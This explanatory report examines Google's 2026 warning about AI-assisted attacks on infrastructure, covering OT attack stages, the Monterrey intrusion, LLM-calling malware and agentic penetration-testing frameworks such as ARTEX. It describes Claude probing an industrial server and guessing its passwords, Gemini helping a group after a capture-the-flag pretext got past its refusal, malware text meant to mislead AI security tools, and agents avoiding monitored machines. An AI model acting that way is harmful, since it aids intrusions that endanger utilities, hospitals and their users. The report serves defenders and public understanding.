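# Google's 2026 warning that hackers are turning AI and legitimate hacking tools against infrastructure

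## How attacks on infrastructure work, and how AI companies learn of them

In August 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks and reports on hacking groups, warned that malicious hackers want to misuse legitimate hacking tools to disrupt factories, hospitals and power grids. The warning concerns critical infrastructure, the systems a society depends on, such as power, water, hospitals and transport. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the AI models behind ChatGPT and Claude, have reported that hostile states and criminals use those models to write attack code and do research.

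GTIG combines Google's own Threat Analysis Group with a team from Mandiant, a security firm that organisations call in after a break-in. Google signed a $5.4 billion deal to buy Mandiant in 2022, according to The Stack. GTIG's vice president, Sandra Joyce, joined Google through that purchase and had held leadership posts at Mandiant since 2015, according to *Sandra Joyce*, a profile by Crane NXT, where she is a board member. The two teams kept separate lists of threat actors (people or groups that carry out or prepare attacks on computer systems), with different names for them. GTIG began to merge the names only in July 2026, with Google's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026). Names now end in Castle for Chinese groups, Ion for Iranian groups, Neptune for North Korean groups, Relic for Russian groups and Comet for criminals. GTIG's stated job is to counter threats to Alphabet,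 Google's parent company, and to its users and customers, according to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025).

Operational technology (OT) runs physical equipment, whereas an office network handles data such as email, invoices and customer records. NIST, the US standards institute, defines OT as systems that detect or cause a direct change in the physical world by monitoring or controlling devices and processes, and finds them in every kind of critical infrastructure. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small industrial computers, run much of this equipment, including pumps, valves and motors. An office computer can restart overnight to install an update, but a controller may have to run for months without stopping, and its owner may need the manufacturer's approval before changing anything on it. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) therefore treats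 performance, reliability and safety as requirements that security measures have to accommodate. As a result, flaws in OT stay unfixed long after they are widely known in the industry.

### From the office to the pump

Suppose a town of 9,000 people gets its water from a utility with six employees, none of them a security specialist. A pump lifts water into a tank on a hill. The PLC at the pumping station starts the pump when the water level falls to four metres and stops it at seven. An outside firm maintains the controls and connects to them remotely.

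Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, divided attacks on industrial control systems into two stages. In the first, attackers break in, spread and learn about the system. In the second, they develop, test and use a way to affect the machinery. The model is older than today's AI, but attackers still have to work in roughly that order, and AI helps with some steps much more than others.

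Attackers start by choosing a victim. They read council minutes, tenders, job advertisements and staff profiles, and look for equipment that can be reached from the internet. A person doing this needs patience, the local language, and enough background to recognize that a product named in a tender is a pump controller. A language model can supply nearly all of this, because it reads quickly, translates, and explains what the product is. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) argues that small, poorly funded operators in sectors such as water may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort in the past, and that automation will probably change that. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

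Next the attackers have to get into the utility's systems. They could send the bookkeeper an email that seems to come from the controls firm, or they could use a vulnerability in the utility's remote-access system. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its set-up that an attacker can use, and the code or procedure that uses it is an exploit. If the manufacturer has issued a patch, a software update that repairs the flaw, the attackers are relying on nobody at the utility having installed it. If no fix exists when attackers learn of the flaw, it is a zero-day. Zero-days are valuable, and an attacker would rarely need one against a utility with six employees when an old flaw or a reused password will do. People need skill to write a believable message or to make somebody else's exploit work on a slightly different system, and AI models can do both.

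Many of the tools used in these attacks are legal. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and professional testers use programs such as Metasploit, a library of exploits, and Cobalt Strike, which imitates an intruder who controls machines remotely. These programs are dual-use, meaning that they were made for legitimate work but attackers use them too. In 2025 Google compared generative AI to these two programs, saying that it gives skilled attackers a helpful framework and lets weaker ones build tools beyond their own ability. The comparison is closer now that testers and attackers also use agentic frameworks, as Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes. These frameworks are software that connects language models to tools and directs them through tasks with many steps.

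The attackers now have access to the bookkeeper's computer, but it doesn't control the pumps. They must collect passwords, map the network and find a path to the controls. To do this, they need to understand how offices manage user accounts and recognise which machine will get them there. An AI agent, a language model that plans a series of steps towards a goal and uses tools to carry them out, can do much of this work.

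A real intrusion got about this far in January 2026, when an unknown attacker entered the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area in Mexico. The utility was one of several Mexican public bodies hit between December 2025 and February 2026. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reconstructs the case from more than 350 recovered files, most of them attack scripts written by AI. The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and build the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to sort the stolen data and write it up in Spanish. One script written by Claude had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, all built on publicly available techniques.

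The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment. While cataloguing the office network, Claude found a server that passes data between the industrial and office sides, rated it an important target, and found that its login page required only a single password. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever reached the industrial systems. The techniques were ordinary, but Claude sped up the work and recognized that the server mattered, which this attacker did not know. Dragos concluded that current models bring no new abilities specific to industrial systems but do make those systems easier to notice for an intruder already in the office network. That conclusion is based on last winter's models, and stronger ones have come out since.

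In the invented town, the attackers are more successful. They find the controls firm's password in a spreadsheet on the office server and use it to log in to the computer from which engineers adjust the PLC. This completes the first stage, though Assante and Lee note that attackers can skip most of it where a controller is directly connected to the internet. The attackers can now see the tank level on a screen and change numbers.

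Attackers break into a water utility and change the tank level at which a pump starts from four metres to zero, so that the pump stays off. The tank holds 1,000 cubic metres and the town uses about 1,500 a day, so a full tank lasts some sixteen hours. Long before it empties, a low-level alarm rings. An operator drives up the hill, finds the pump idle and switches it from automatic to manual, so the town never loses water.

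To leave it dry, the attackers would have to know much more: how long the water in the tank lasts, which alarms exist and whom they alert, and what the operators do by hand when the screen looks wrong. A model can explain the PLC's manual and, if the attackers have stolen the controller's program, much of its logic, but it can't tell them about undocumented wiring, such as a float switch that an electrician connected directly to the pump years ago. Assante and Lee also put a testing phase before any serious attack, and the attackers may have to buy the same equipment for it. A model can help write a simulation, but somebody still has to check whether it matches the pumping station.

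According to Assante and Lee, knocking out a control system is far easier than making it do what the attacker wants, and doing that repeatedly is harder still. They sort the effects into loss, denial and manipulation, each of which can affect the operators' view of the process, their control over it, or the safety systems. Manipulation worries them most, because false readings can lead people or safety equipment to do the wrong thing.

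Some industrial equipment is so delicate that scanning the network for devices can make a communication card fail. A clumsy intruder, or an AI agent that tries everything, could therefore stop equipment without understanding how it works. People also commonly mistake attacks on office systems for attacks on physical operations. A utility that announces a cyberattack may have lost its billing system while every pump kept running. When an attack is reported, it therefore matters whether the attackers reached the office systems, the controls or the physical process, and whether they meant to.

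### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody watches an attack like this from start to finish. The public learns about hackers' use of AI from a handful of sources that each cover a different part of it.

Account logs are the source that only AI companies have. Google can examine what an account asked Gemini, its own model, and what Gemini answered. These logs sometimes reveal details of an attacker's operation. An Iranian state group that GTIG then called TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, and Google used these to disrupt the wider campaign. But the logs only record the exchange with Gemini, so the company may never learn whether the code ran or whom it hit. A request also may not show whether the user is an attacker. Gemini first refused to help a Chinese group, then helped when the group claimed to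 be in a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking competition for learners and professionals. Google conceded that the same questions from a real contestant would have been harmless.

Each company can also see only how its own models are used. In June 2025 GTIG found that APT28, a Russian state group, was using malware against Ukraine that got its commands from a language model as it ran. The malware used Qwen, a Chinese model, through Hugging Face, which hosts models from many developers. GTIG learned of this from the malware itself, and Gemini's logs would not have shown it. When an attacker runs an open model on his own computer, no company has an account log of it.

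Companies often report how many accounts they have banned, which shows that abuse exists but not how much there is or how many people are responsible. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes one Chinese group that tried out a script for registering and cancelling premium accounts automatically, and another that pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a relay. If a company bans 200 accounts in a quarter, they might belong to 200 people or to three people with a script. They might account for nearly all of the abuse on the service or a fiftieth of it, since nobody knows how much went unnoticed. If the figure doubles in the next quarter, abuse may have grown or detection may have improved.

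Incident responders investigate and clean up break-ins from the victim's side. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of this work in 2025. Investigators can establish how the intruders entered, what they took and whether they reached the controls. They see only victims who noticed something and called for help, and small utilities are unlikely to be well represented among a large firm's clients. They also can't see the attacker's screen, so a command typed by a person may leave the same trace as one issued by an agent. Industrial sites are the hardest to investigate because many keep few records of activity on their control networks. In 2015, Assante and Lee complained of sparse forensic evidence.

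Captured malware is stronger evidence of AI use when the program calls a model while it runs, because the code contains the prompts. Even then, it may not show that anyone has used the malware. GTIG found one program, PROMPTFLUX, that was built to have Gemini rewrite its code to evade antivirus software, but parts of it were unfinished and it could not compromise a victim's network.

When code was written before an attack, investigators can only infer whether AI wrote it. In May 2026 Google reported that a criminal group had a zero-day exploit that bypassed the second login step of a widely used administration tool. Google said it had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw. It did not think the model was Gemini, so it had no log to consult. It based its judgment on the script's many teaching-style comments, its tidy textbook layout, and a severity score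 that the model had apparently made up. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then had a model write the code. Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, called the exploit the only confirmed case of its kind that Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) had seen from a threat actor.

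Attackers sometimes leave their own files exposed online, and most of what is known about the Monterrey case comes from such a mistake. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* reports that researchers at the security start-up Gambit Security came across the attacker's conversations with Claude, which were accessible online. These conversations are the best available evidence of what the person did and what the model did. According to the same article, about 75% of the remote commands in the campaign came from AI-assisted work, though that figure doesn't measure how much of the difficult work involved AI. Cybersecurity Dive adds that the attackers compromised several of the victims by manual hacking. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* notes that Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts, but the public account of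 the case began with Gambit's discovery. Because exposed files come from attackers who made mistakes, they may not show how more careful attackers work.

Government advisories draw on victims' reports and on intelligence that companies lack. Attribution, the judgement of who is behind an attack, often appears in them, usually with a stated degree of confidence. Agencies write advisories to tell defenders what to fix and tend to withhold victims' names and the underlying evidence, so outsiders can seldom check the reasoning. Unless investigators obtained the attackers' chats or tools, an advisory will contain little about their use of AI. Companies' attributions can be just as hard to compare. Google warns that no two organisations have the same view of the threats, so one firm's definition of a hacking group rarely matches another's exactly.

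Nearly everyone who publishes this evidence also has something to sell. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) describes Google as both the maker of Gemini and a defender. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents GTIG's November findings and promotes the company's AI Threat Defense product in the same post. An AI developer has reason to stress the accounts it caught, and a security firm has reason to stress the danger. These interests don't make the findings false, but admissions that go against the publisher's interest deserve extra weight. One example is Google's account of how an attacker got past Gemini's refusal by using a contest as a pretext. Another is the report from Dragos, which sells protection for industrial systems and would profit from alarm, that the attack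 on Monterrey's controls had failed and that the AI had added nothing new to it.

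## What Google warned of, and the findings behind it

The factories, hospitals and power grids in the warning come from *AI is about to supercharge cyberattacks*, which the US news site Axios published on 25 October 2025, ten months before the date usually given for the warning. Axios described a possible future in which automated attacks "could halt production at factories, knock hospitals offline or control power grids". A few lines later, Joyce makes a narrower claim, that her team had seen evidence of malicious hackers attempting to use legitimate, AI-powered hacking tools. She doesn't name the tools or the hackers in the article, and none of her remarks there concern factories, hospitals or power grids.

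Axios reported OpenAI's and Anthropic's findings in the same article. The warning credited to GTIG in August 2026 therefore combines Axios' own scenario with Joyce's observation and the two AI companies' findings. Together, these make it sound as if Google had caught hackers preparing to shut down hospitals with testing tools. Nothing Joyce said in October supports that, and no August 2026 statement from her naming those targets has surfaced. Somebody most likely restated the October article under a later date.

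Much of that article is forecast. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, expected state hackers to automate everything from finding flaws to launching tailored attacks within three to twelve months. Anthropic reported a first case within weeks, in November 2025, when it said suspected Chinese state hackers had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations. The attack was espionage rather than sabotage, and according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025), the company considered it the first documented attack of its kind.

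The survey figure in the October article is weaker evidence than it looks. Deep Instinct, which sells AI-powered security software, surveyed security professionals, and half of those at critical infrastructure organisations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year. Most of them can't have known, since even investigators often can't tell an agent's commands from a person's. Microsoft found that AI-automated phishing emails had a click-through rate of 54%, against 12% for other phishing emails. Clicks are easier to measure, but this finding concerns office email, and an attacker who gets into an office worker's inbox is still far from controlling equipment such as pumps.

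GTIG's chief analyst, John Hultquist, commented on infrastructure in August 2026. *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), a 17 August article in the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS, reports his remarks among the warnings that experts gave around Black Hat and DEF CON, two hacking conferences. Hultquist argued that industrial control systems used to owe much of their safety to obscurity, because only a few specialists understood them and attackers seldom had that knowledge. He said an attacker can now have an AI agent learn the system and carry out the attack, so groups a rank below the most capable states could gain abilities that only those states used to have.

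Hultquist's argument about obscurity is strong for knowledge of products and much weaker for knowledge of a particular site. Product knowledge includes the manuals, the programming languages and the ways controllers exchange data. Much of this is in a model's training data, or the model can look it up, as Claude did in Monterrey. But an attacker who wants to cause lasting damage also has to know the plant itself, down to its undocumented wiring. The argument therefore gives reason to expect more intruders who reach the controls and change something, but not nearly as many who could leave a town without water.

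Even without AI, obscurity was not protecting small utilities. According to CBINEWS, most victims in a recent series of attacks on US water systems were small utilities whose PLCs were accessible from the internet and had default or weak passwords, and there is no evidence that the attackers used AI.

More warnings followed later in August. Sabin (2026) wrote about a wave of attacks on utilities in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, published on 25 August. Two days later, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies published an open letter saying that little time was left to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) connected the letter to hospitals and water treatment plants. Anyone following the news that month could easily have attributed all these warnings to Google.

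### Joyce's statements from April to August

In October 2025 Joyce still described AI mainly as an assistant, telling Axios that Chinese hackers were using it as "a buddy" in influence operations and other schemes. By late April 2026 she said it was adding to attackers' scale, speed and sophistication, and spoke of "a very big sense of urgency to patch very quickly". ChannelLife US's *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (2026) reports that fully agentic, mass-scale attacks were not yet common, although Joyce thought the underlying capability was developing quickly.

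Joyce was talking about software that breaks into large numbers of victims with hardly anyone directing it. Attackers had already used AI for a large part of the work in real break-ins, including the one in Monterrey, but a person directed that campaign and its victims were a handful of public bodies.

Joyce described two futures that worried her when she testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June. In the first, attackers could find and exploit software flaws in bulk before defenders had fixed them. She expected AI to make software safer, but thought that attackers "may have the initiative in the short term". In the second, an attacker uses AI agents to run many operations cheaply and quickly against security teams that are tired, slow to patch and organised around human reaction times.

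Joyce had some evidence for both. APT45, a North Korean state group, had sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse exploits, and had built up a stock of exploits that it could hardly have assembled by hand. A suspected Chinese group had used an agent against technology firms in Asia. The agent mapped the target with open-source tools, kept a memory of what it found, and chose for itself which tool to use next. The same group used a penetration-testing framework with several agents to find and confirm vulnerabilities. The group's use of these tools is the closest her testimony comes to the October remark about legitimate hacking tools, and one of them, HexStrike, had been published for security testing. Joyce also told the subcommittee that attackers were exploiting newly disclosed flaws before victims could patch them, and that agents can move rapidly through a network once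 inside, but she described no specific case of either.

She said attackers don't need the most advanced models. A weaker model can find vulnerabilities if it has a good harness, the software that gives it tools and keeps it on task. If she is right, keeping the strongest models away from hackers will delay them less than one might hope, because anyone can keep improving the harness around a model that is already available.

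Criminals also attack AI software itself. TeamPCP, a group that Google tracks as UNC6780, claimed responsibility for tampering with popular projects on GitHub, where programmers share code. Joyce warned that the tampering could expose the secret keys that victims' programs use to log in to AI services, and that thieves could use those keys to get further into the victims' systems.

The hearing covered both critical infrastructure and AI, but Joyce's written testimony discusses infrastructure only as something to defend. She reported no AI-assisted attack on a power company, a water utility or a hospital. Much of the testimony describes Google's own four-step programme of automated defence, which the company also sells.

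By August she sounded calmer. Two outlets summarised an interview in which she argued that AI does more good than harm in security. *Google Security Chief* (2026), dated 11 August, reports that she pointed to "plenty of evidence that more zero-days are being found than ever before" and counted this in the defenders' favour. She said her team had followed attackers' use of AI for about eight years. For a long time, attackers used it to make fake images and other material for tricking people. Later, models could give usable answers to technical questions about hacking, and the era of autonomous systems with that knowledge had now begun. Even so, she saw no reason for panic among people who are not security officers and whom no serious attacker has singled out.

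Researchers are finding more zero-days, but that isn't obviously good news for a hospital. A newly found flaw does no harm if its finder reports it, the manufacturer writes a patch and the owner installs it. *Google tehdit istihbaratı başkanı* (2026), a summary in the Turkish newspaper Sabah that appears to draw on the same interview, says that reports are flooding the programmes that pay people for finding flaws, and that many companies are struggling to patch their systems. Attackers can compare the old software with the new to work out what was wrong, so the patch itself puts a PLC at risk until its owner can stop the PLC to install it.

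AI could help defenders on balance, as Joyce says, and still bring a few bad years for water utilities. Her calm remarks in August were about the whole field and ordinary users, while in June she was describing a period in which attackers move first. That period will be hardest on the organizations that are slowest to patch, many of which run infrastructure.

Her April comments have become outdated the fastest. Google titled its September report on attackers' use of AI *From Prompting to Autonomy*, and by 16 November it was writing that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

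### Malware that calls a language model

In October 2025, Joyce told Axios that Russian government hackers were experimenting with AI-powered malware against Ukrainian organisations. At the time, Google had not yet found the AI-developed exploit that later became its main piece of evidence. It published the details of the malware in early November.

Ordinary malware contains its own instructions, so a security firm that has a copy can write a rule to detect the same code elsewhere. Malware that calls a language model contains written requests instead, and a way to reach the model. After infecting a machine, it sends a request, receives commands or code in reply, and runs them. The reply can differ each time, which makes it harder to detect, and the network traffic may look like an employee using a popular AI service.

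Geller (2025), in *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive*, summed up Google's report as describing at least five malware families that use AI to reinvent themselves and hide. The five were more varied than this suggests, and Google had seen only three of them in real operations. Of those three, the Russian program, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, prompted the model for commands to collect information about the computer and copy documents from it. QUIETVAULT stole programmers' login tokens, then used AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to look for more secrets. FRUITSHELL contained text meant to mislead security products built on language models. The other two were experiments. PROMPTLOCK is ransomware that has a model write its scripts, and PROMPTFLUX is the unfinished program that was meant to have Gemini rewrite its code.

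In February 2026 Google described another piece of malware, HONESTCUE. It used Gemini to generate the source code for the next stage of the attack, then compiled and ran that code in memory, leaving no file on disk for a scanner to find. Google did not link it to any known group.

In all these cases the model did small jobs. A competent programmer could have written PROMPTSTEAL's commands in advance, which would have made the program more reliable. Depending on a model is also a weakness, because the malware loses its instructions if the AI company cancels the key, and the attack may fail unpredictably if the model answers badly. Attacks on infrastructure face a further obstacle, since a well-run control network has no direct connection to the internet and malware there could not reach a remote model. An attacker would have to include a small model with the malware or find a utility that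 had connected its controls to the internet. The attacks on US water systems showed that many utilities have done so.

### The zero-day exploit

On 11 May 2026, Google announced that it believed an AI model had helped a criminal group develop a zero-day exploit. O'Brien (2026), in *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI*, noted that the company shared limited information about the attackers. Google also did not name the software that the exploit targeted.

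The flaw was in an open-source program that administrators use to manage computers through a web browser. After the password, the program can require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A developer had made a mistaken assumption in the login code about what to trust, and the exploit used it to skip the second step. The attacker still needed a valid username and password, but criminals buy and steal those in large numbers, which is why the second step exists.

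Google suspected that an AI model was involved for two reasons. The first was the style of the script, which had teaching comments and a made-up severity score. The second was the nature of the flaw. Many automated tools look for flaws by feeding a program garbled data until it crashes, but this flaw doesn't cause a crash. The code does what its author intended, and the mistake is in that intention. Finding it requires understanding what the login is supposed to guarantee and seeing that the code doesn't guarantee it, which language models can do.

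Human testers have also found flaws in login systems for decades, so the type of flaw makes it more plausible, but not certain, that a model found this one as well as writing the script. If the model only wrote the script, it saved the criminals some hours of programming, but if it also found the flaw, it saved them from having to buy one or spend weeks looking for one.

Despite this doubt, later accounts have stated the claim more firmly than Google did. In May Google had "high confidence" that a model had supported the work. Common Dreams reported that the hackers had used AI to detect the vulnerability, and didn't qualify the claim in that sentence. In June Joyce told the subcommittee that the criminals had used a model "to support the discovery and weaponization" of the flaw, and on the same page called the case "confirmed". Unless Google has evidence that it hasn't published, "high confidence"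 is the better description.

The doubt is about what this one group did. Models' ability to find unknown flaws is well established. Google uses its own system, CodeMender, to find and repair such flaws, and Meserole told the same hearing that leading agents can identify new vulnerabilities by themselves.

The criminals planned a mass exploitation campaign, which means using the flaw against as many systems as possible, usually before the software's developers can respond. According to Joyce, Google worked with the affected vendor, which patched the flaw before mass exploitation could occur. This account doesn't rule out that the group had tried the exploit on a few victims. The exploit would also still work against systems whose administrators didn't install the patch.

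A mass campaign targets whoever runs the vulnerable software, so one that exploits a widely used administration tool will reach some hospitals and utilities among other users, even though the flaw was not specific to infrastructure. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, raised the alarm after the announcement, and Common Dreams quoted an expert who called it irresponsible to release technology that can destabilise critical systems and deal with the consequences later. It is unclear which company that criticism should apply to, because Google did not establish which model the criminals had used.

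Joyce inferred that states were doing significant research in this area, and expected that other zero-days developed with AI were already in use. She offered no example, but there is good reason to take her expectation seriously. Google recognised this exploit largely by its comments and layout, which an attacker could easily have cleaned up. Google would then have had little reason to suspect that AI was involved. Its count of one therefore includes only attackers who left such signs, and the true number could be much higher.

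### How fast attackers use flaws, and how often they hit hospitals

Joyce's call to patch quickly is based on a trend that Google's Mandiant team has tracked for years, in which attackers exploit flaws sooner and sooner. According to Joyce, the break-ins Google investigates most often begin with an exploit. Mandiant calculates the time to exploit, which is the average number of days between the release of a patch and the first known use of the flaw. It was 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and five days for 2023. For 2025 Mandiant estimated it at minus seven days, or a week before the patch was released.

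A few zero-days that went unnoticed for a long time can make the average negative even when most patches came before the first attack. Suppose attackers first use three flaws two, four and six days after the patch, and a fourth flaw forty days before it. The average is minus seven days, although an owner who patched within a day would have been safe in three of the four cases. The average shows that attackers are quick and that zero-days are a large part of the problem, but a particular utility can't use it to work out how many days it has to patch.

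The trend also doesn't show how much AI contributed. Time to exploit had already fallen from 63 days to five by 2023, when language models were still poor at writing exploits, so most of the fall must have other causes. AI may well have caused some of the decline since then, but an average can't separate its effect from that of better-organised criminals or a few very active spy agencies.

The distinction makes little practical difference to owners of industrial equipment. An operator who can stop a controller for maintenance only twice a year was too slow when attackers took 63 days, and still is. Such operators have to rely on keeping the equipment off the internet and noticing intruders early.

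Google's figure on hospitals also predates the warning. In a February 2025 report on cybercrime, Google wrote that health care's share of posts on data-leak sites had doubled in three years. Extortion gangs run these sites. They steal an organisation's files, often lock its computers too, and publish its name or data to force it to pay.

The share may have doubled because gangs attacked more hospitals or because hospitals refused more often to pay. A victim who pays quickly may never appear on the site. The share alone also doesn't show how many health organisations were named. If health care goes from 4% of posts to 8% while the total number of posts also doubles, four times as many are being named. Google's figure doesn't measure the use of AI, and nearly all of the three years it covers came before Google had reported any malware that calls a language model.

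When a gang locks a hospital's patient records, staff go back to paper, postpone operations and may send ambulances elsewhere, even if the attackers never touch a ventilator. A hospital, unlike a water utility, depends on its office computers for its main work, so a gang can disrupt it by breaking into an ordinary network, without knowing anything about industrial controllers. A flaw that lets attackers skip the second login step of an administration tool could give them that access.

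## Penetration-testing tools that became attack agents

Hackers were using penetration testers' tools long before language models could run them. In October 2022 Google's Threat Analysis Group disrupted a campaign by APT41, a Chinese state group, against a media organisation in Taiwan. APT41 had sent phishing emails linking to a password-protected file on Google Drive that contained Google Command and Control (GC2), an open-source program. Red teams, testers who simulate attacks, use GC2 to control machines they have broken into. APT41 also used it against an Italian job-search site, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers have turned Google's ethical hacking tool*.

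GC2 exchanges data only with Google's own domains, which makes it harder to detect, according to its developer's notes. This is useful to testers, whose clients want to know whether their security team would notice an intruder hidden in ordinary office traffic, but it also gave APT41 the same disguise for free.

Free tools save attackers work and help hide them, since investigators can learn little about who carried out an attack from a program that thousands of people have downloaded. Until recently, though, attackers needed skill to use these tools. A Metasploit user had to know which of its exploits suited the target machine and what to try when the first one failed.

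### What an agentic framework adds

An agentic framework hands those decisions to a language model. It gives the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model picks one. The framework runs that tool and returns the output as text, which the model uses to choose the next step. This continues until the model reaches the goal or stops without reaching it. The tools can be the same scanners that people have used for years.

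In the invented town, an outside firm maintains the pumps. A scanner would list the firm's web pages, including an old portal where customers once reported faults, and then stop. A person would have to notice that nobody looks after the portal, find out what software it runs, and decide whether it is a more promising target than the mail server. In a framework, the model does all this. If an attempt fails, it reads the error message and tries something else. It can do this for forty such firms at once.

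A long intrusion produces more text than a model can process at once, so frameworks store their findings outside the model. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains how this works in ARTEX, the framework with the most confirmed victims so far. An operator enters a target and an objective, and has relatively little to do once the job is running. A planner agent splits the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. The framework records the machines, findings and progress in a graph of linked entries that all the agents share. If one worker finds a password, the planner can send another to try it elsewhere.

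Talos, Cisco's security research group, has seen frameworks of this kind automate every stage of an attack. One of them, Hephaestus, installs with a single script and receives commands through the messaging app Telegram.

### HexStrike, PentAGI and CAIRN

A developer who goes by 0x4m4 publishes HexStrike on GitHub for the stated purpose of security testing. HexStrike connects testing tools to existing AI assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software. Any assistant that supports the standard can run the tools.

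Google reported in May that the suspected Chinese group Joyce described to Congress had used HexStrike against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent cybersecurity platform in East Asia. The group paired it with Graphiti, a memory system that records facts and when each was true. This helps in a long intrusion because a weakness the agent found earlier may no longer exist. The other framework Joyce described, which confirmed vulnerabilities, was Strix.

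Google saw this as a move towards frameworks that need minimal human oversight. But it described only reconnaissance and checking, and reported no stolen data or stopped machines. The case is good evidence that a group with suspected state links has tried these tools on real companies, though it is weak evidence of how much the tools can achieve there.

PentAGI displays an attack as a graph on a web page as it unfolds. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that somebody used a tool derived from PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia for weaknesses. Scanning alone does little harm, and strangers constantly scan every organisation on the internet. Talos found more than 700 publicly reachable copies of PentAGI online. Many of these probably belong to testers and students, so the number is a better measure of the tool's popularity than of its misuse.

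Geller (2026) reports in *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns* that attackers used CAIRN in a campaign against aerospace organisations, and Matthews adds that some of the targets were American. Google linked the framework to actual intrusion activity, which goes beyond scanning, but neither account names a victim or reports a loss. Spies have long targeted aerospace firms to steal designs rather than to disrupt production.

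### ARTEX

A developer using the pseudonym Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026 and said it was for authorised tests within an agreed scope. Attackers were using it by August. The FBI issued a public warning on 13 November. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists energy, health care and manufacturing among the sectors attackers have targeted with it.

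Those three sectors closely match the power grids, hospitals and factories in the October 2025 article, but the FBI singles out a different kind of harm. Criminals attacked South Korean financial institutions and took personal information on about 67,000 people. Others targeted customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup in a supply-chain attack, in which intruders reach their victims through a supplier. This gave them a way into more than 2,250 tenants, the separate customer accounts on a shared service.

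The second case is more directly relevant to hospitals, which restore their records from backups after a ransomware attack. An intruder who can reach those backups can make the attack far worse. However, the FBI's figure is the number of tenants the attackers could reach, and they may not have entered all of them or deleted anything.

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the campaign with the most known targets, run by a group with links to China that the security firm calls VAPOR PANDA. Trent's summary of the findings, *ARTEX at Scale* (2026), reports that the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in the 11 days from 17 October. Red Code's *Chinese hackers use ARTEX AI in automated attacks against 200 orgs* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed at least nine compromises and saw the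 agents trying passwords and scanning for login details at other targets.

Nine out of 200 is a success rate of less than 5%, but the group still broke in nine times in eleven days and lost very little from the failures. Red Code lists nuclear energy among the targeted sectors, but this shows only that the agents tried to break in there, not that they succeeded.

People still ran the campaign, with agents doing the work. Trent describes one human operator directing a hierarchy of agents, while Red Code refers to operators in the plural. The agents shared what they had learned and tried another route when blocked. They also avoided computers with endpoint detection software, which watches a machine for signs of intrusion. The FBI noted similar behaviour in agents that identified which Windows machines lacked CrowdStrike's sensor. Where such software was running, it blocked several attempts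 to spread to the servers that manage a network's accounts.

This behaviour is a problem for utilities. Pump controllers can't run endpoint detection software, and the old computers engineers use to adjust them often don't. An agent that avoids monitored machines will tend to end up on unmonitored ones, which in a utility include those used to control the pumps.

Running so many agents takes a lot of computing. In one intrusion, ARTEX used about 1.4 billion input tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure and charge for text, on planning alone. Much of that total probably came from the planner rereading its own records before each decision. If a million tokens cost 20 cents, the planning would have cost $280, less than most professional testers charge for a day.

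ARTEX comes without an AI model, and users can connect Claude, GPT or several Chinese models. Investigators who examined attacker-controlled copies found mainly DeepSeek's Flash models in use. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, low price and lack of visible guardrails when the user presented the work as penetration testing. Google also found attackers breaking into companies' cloud accounts to run AI at the victims' expense, and Matthews reports that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a single day.

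Some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours. The agents' heavy traffic may well set off alarms, but the FBI warns that defenders then have little time to act. A small utility whose only technician reads the alerts in the morning would learn of an overnight attack after it had ended.

### The server running exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026, Google announced that it had found an exposed server containing exploit_agent, a system that automatically turns software patches into attacks. It watches for updates, compares the versions to identify the flaw, and tries to exploit it on machines that haven't been updated. The system consults several AI models and needs only limited human intervention, according to Lazzaroni (2026) in *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA*.

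The operator appears to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'* reports that Russian-language clues pointed to a Russian speaker. That is weak evidence for attribution, because a couple of hundred million people in many countries speak Russian, and nothing in it points to a government.

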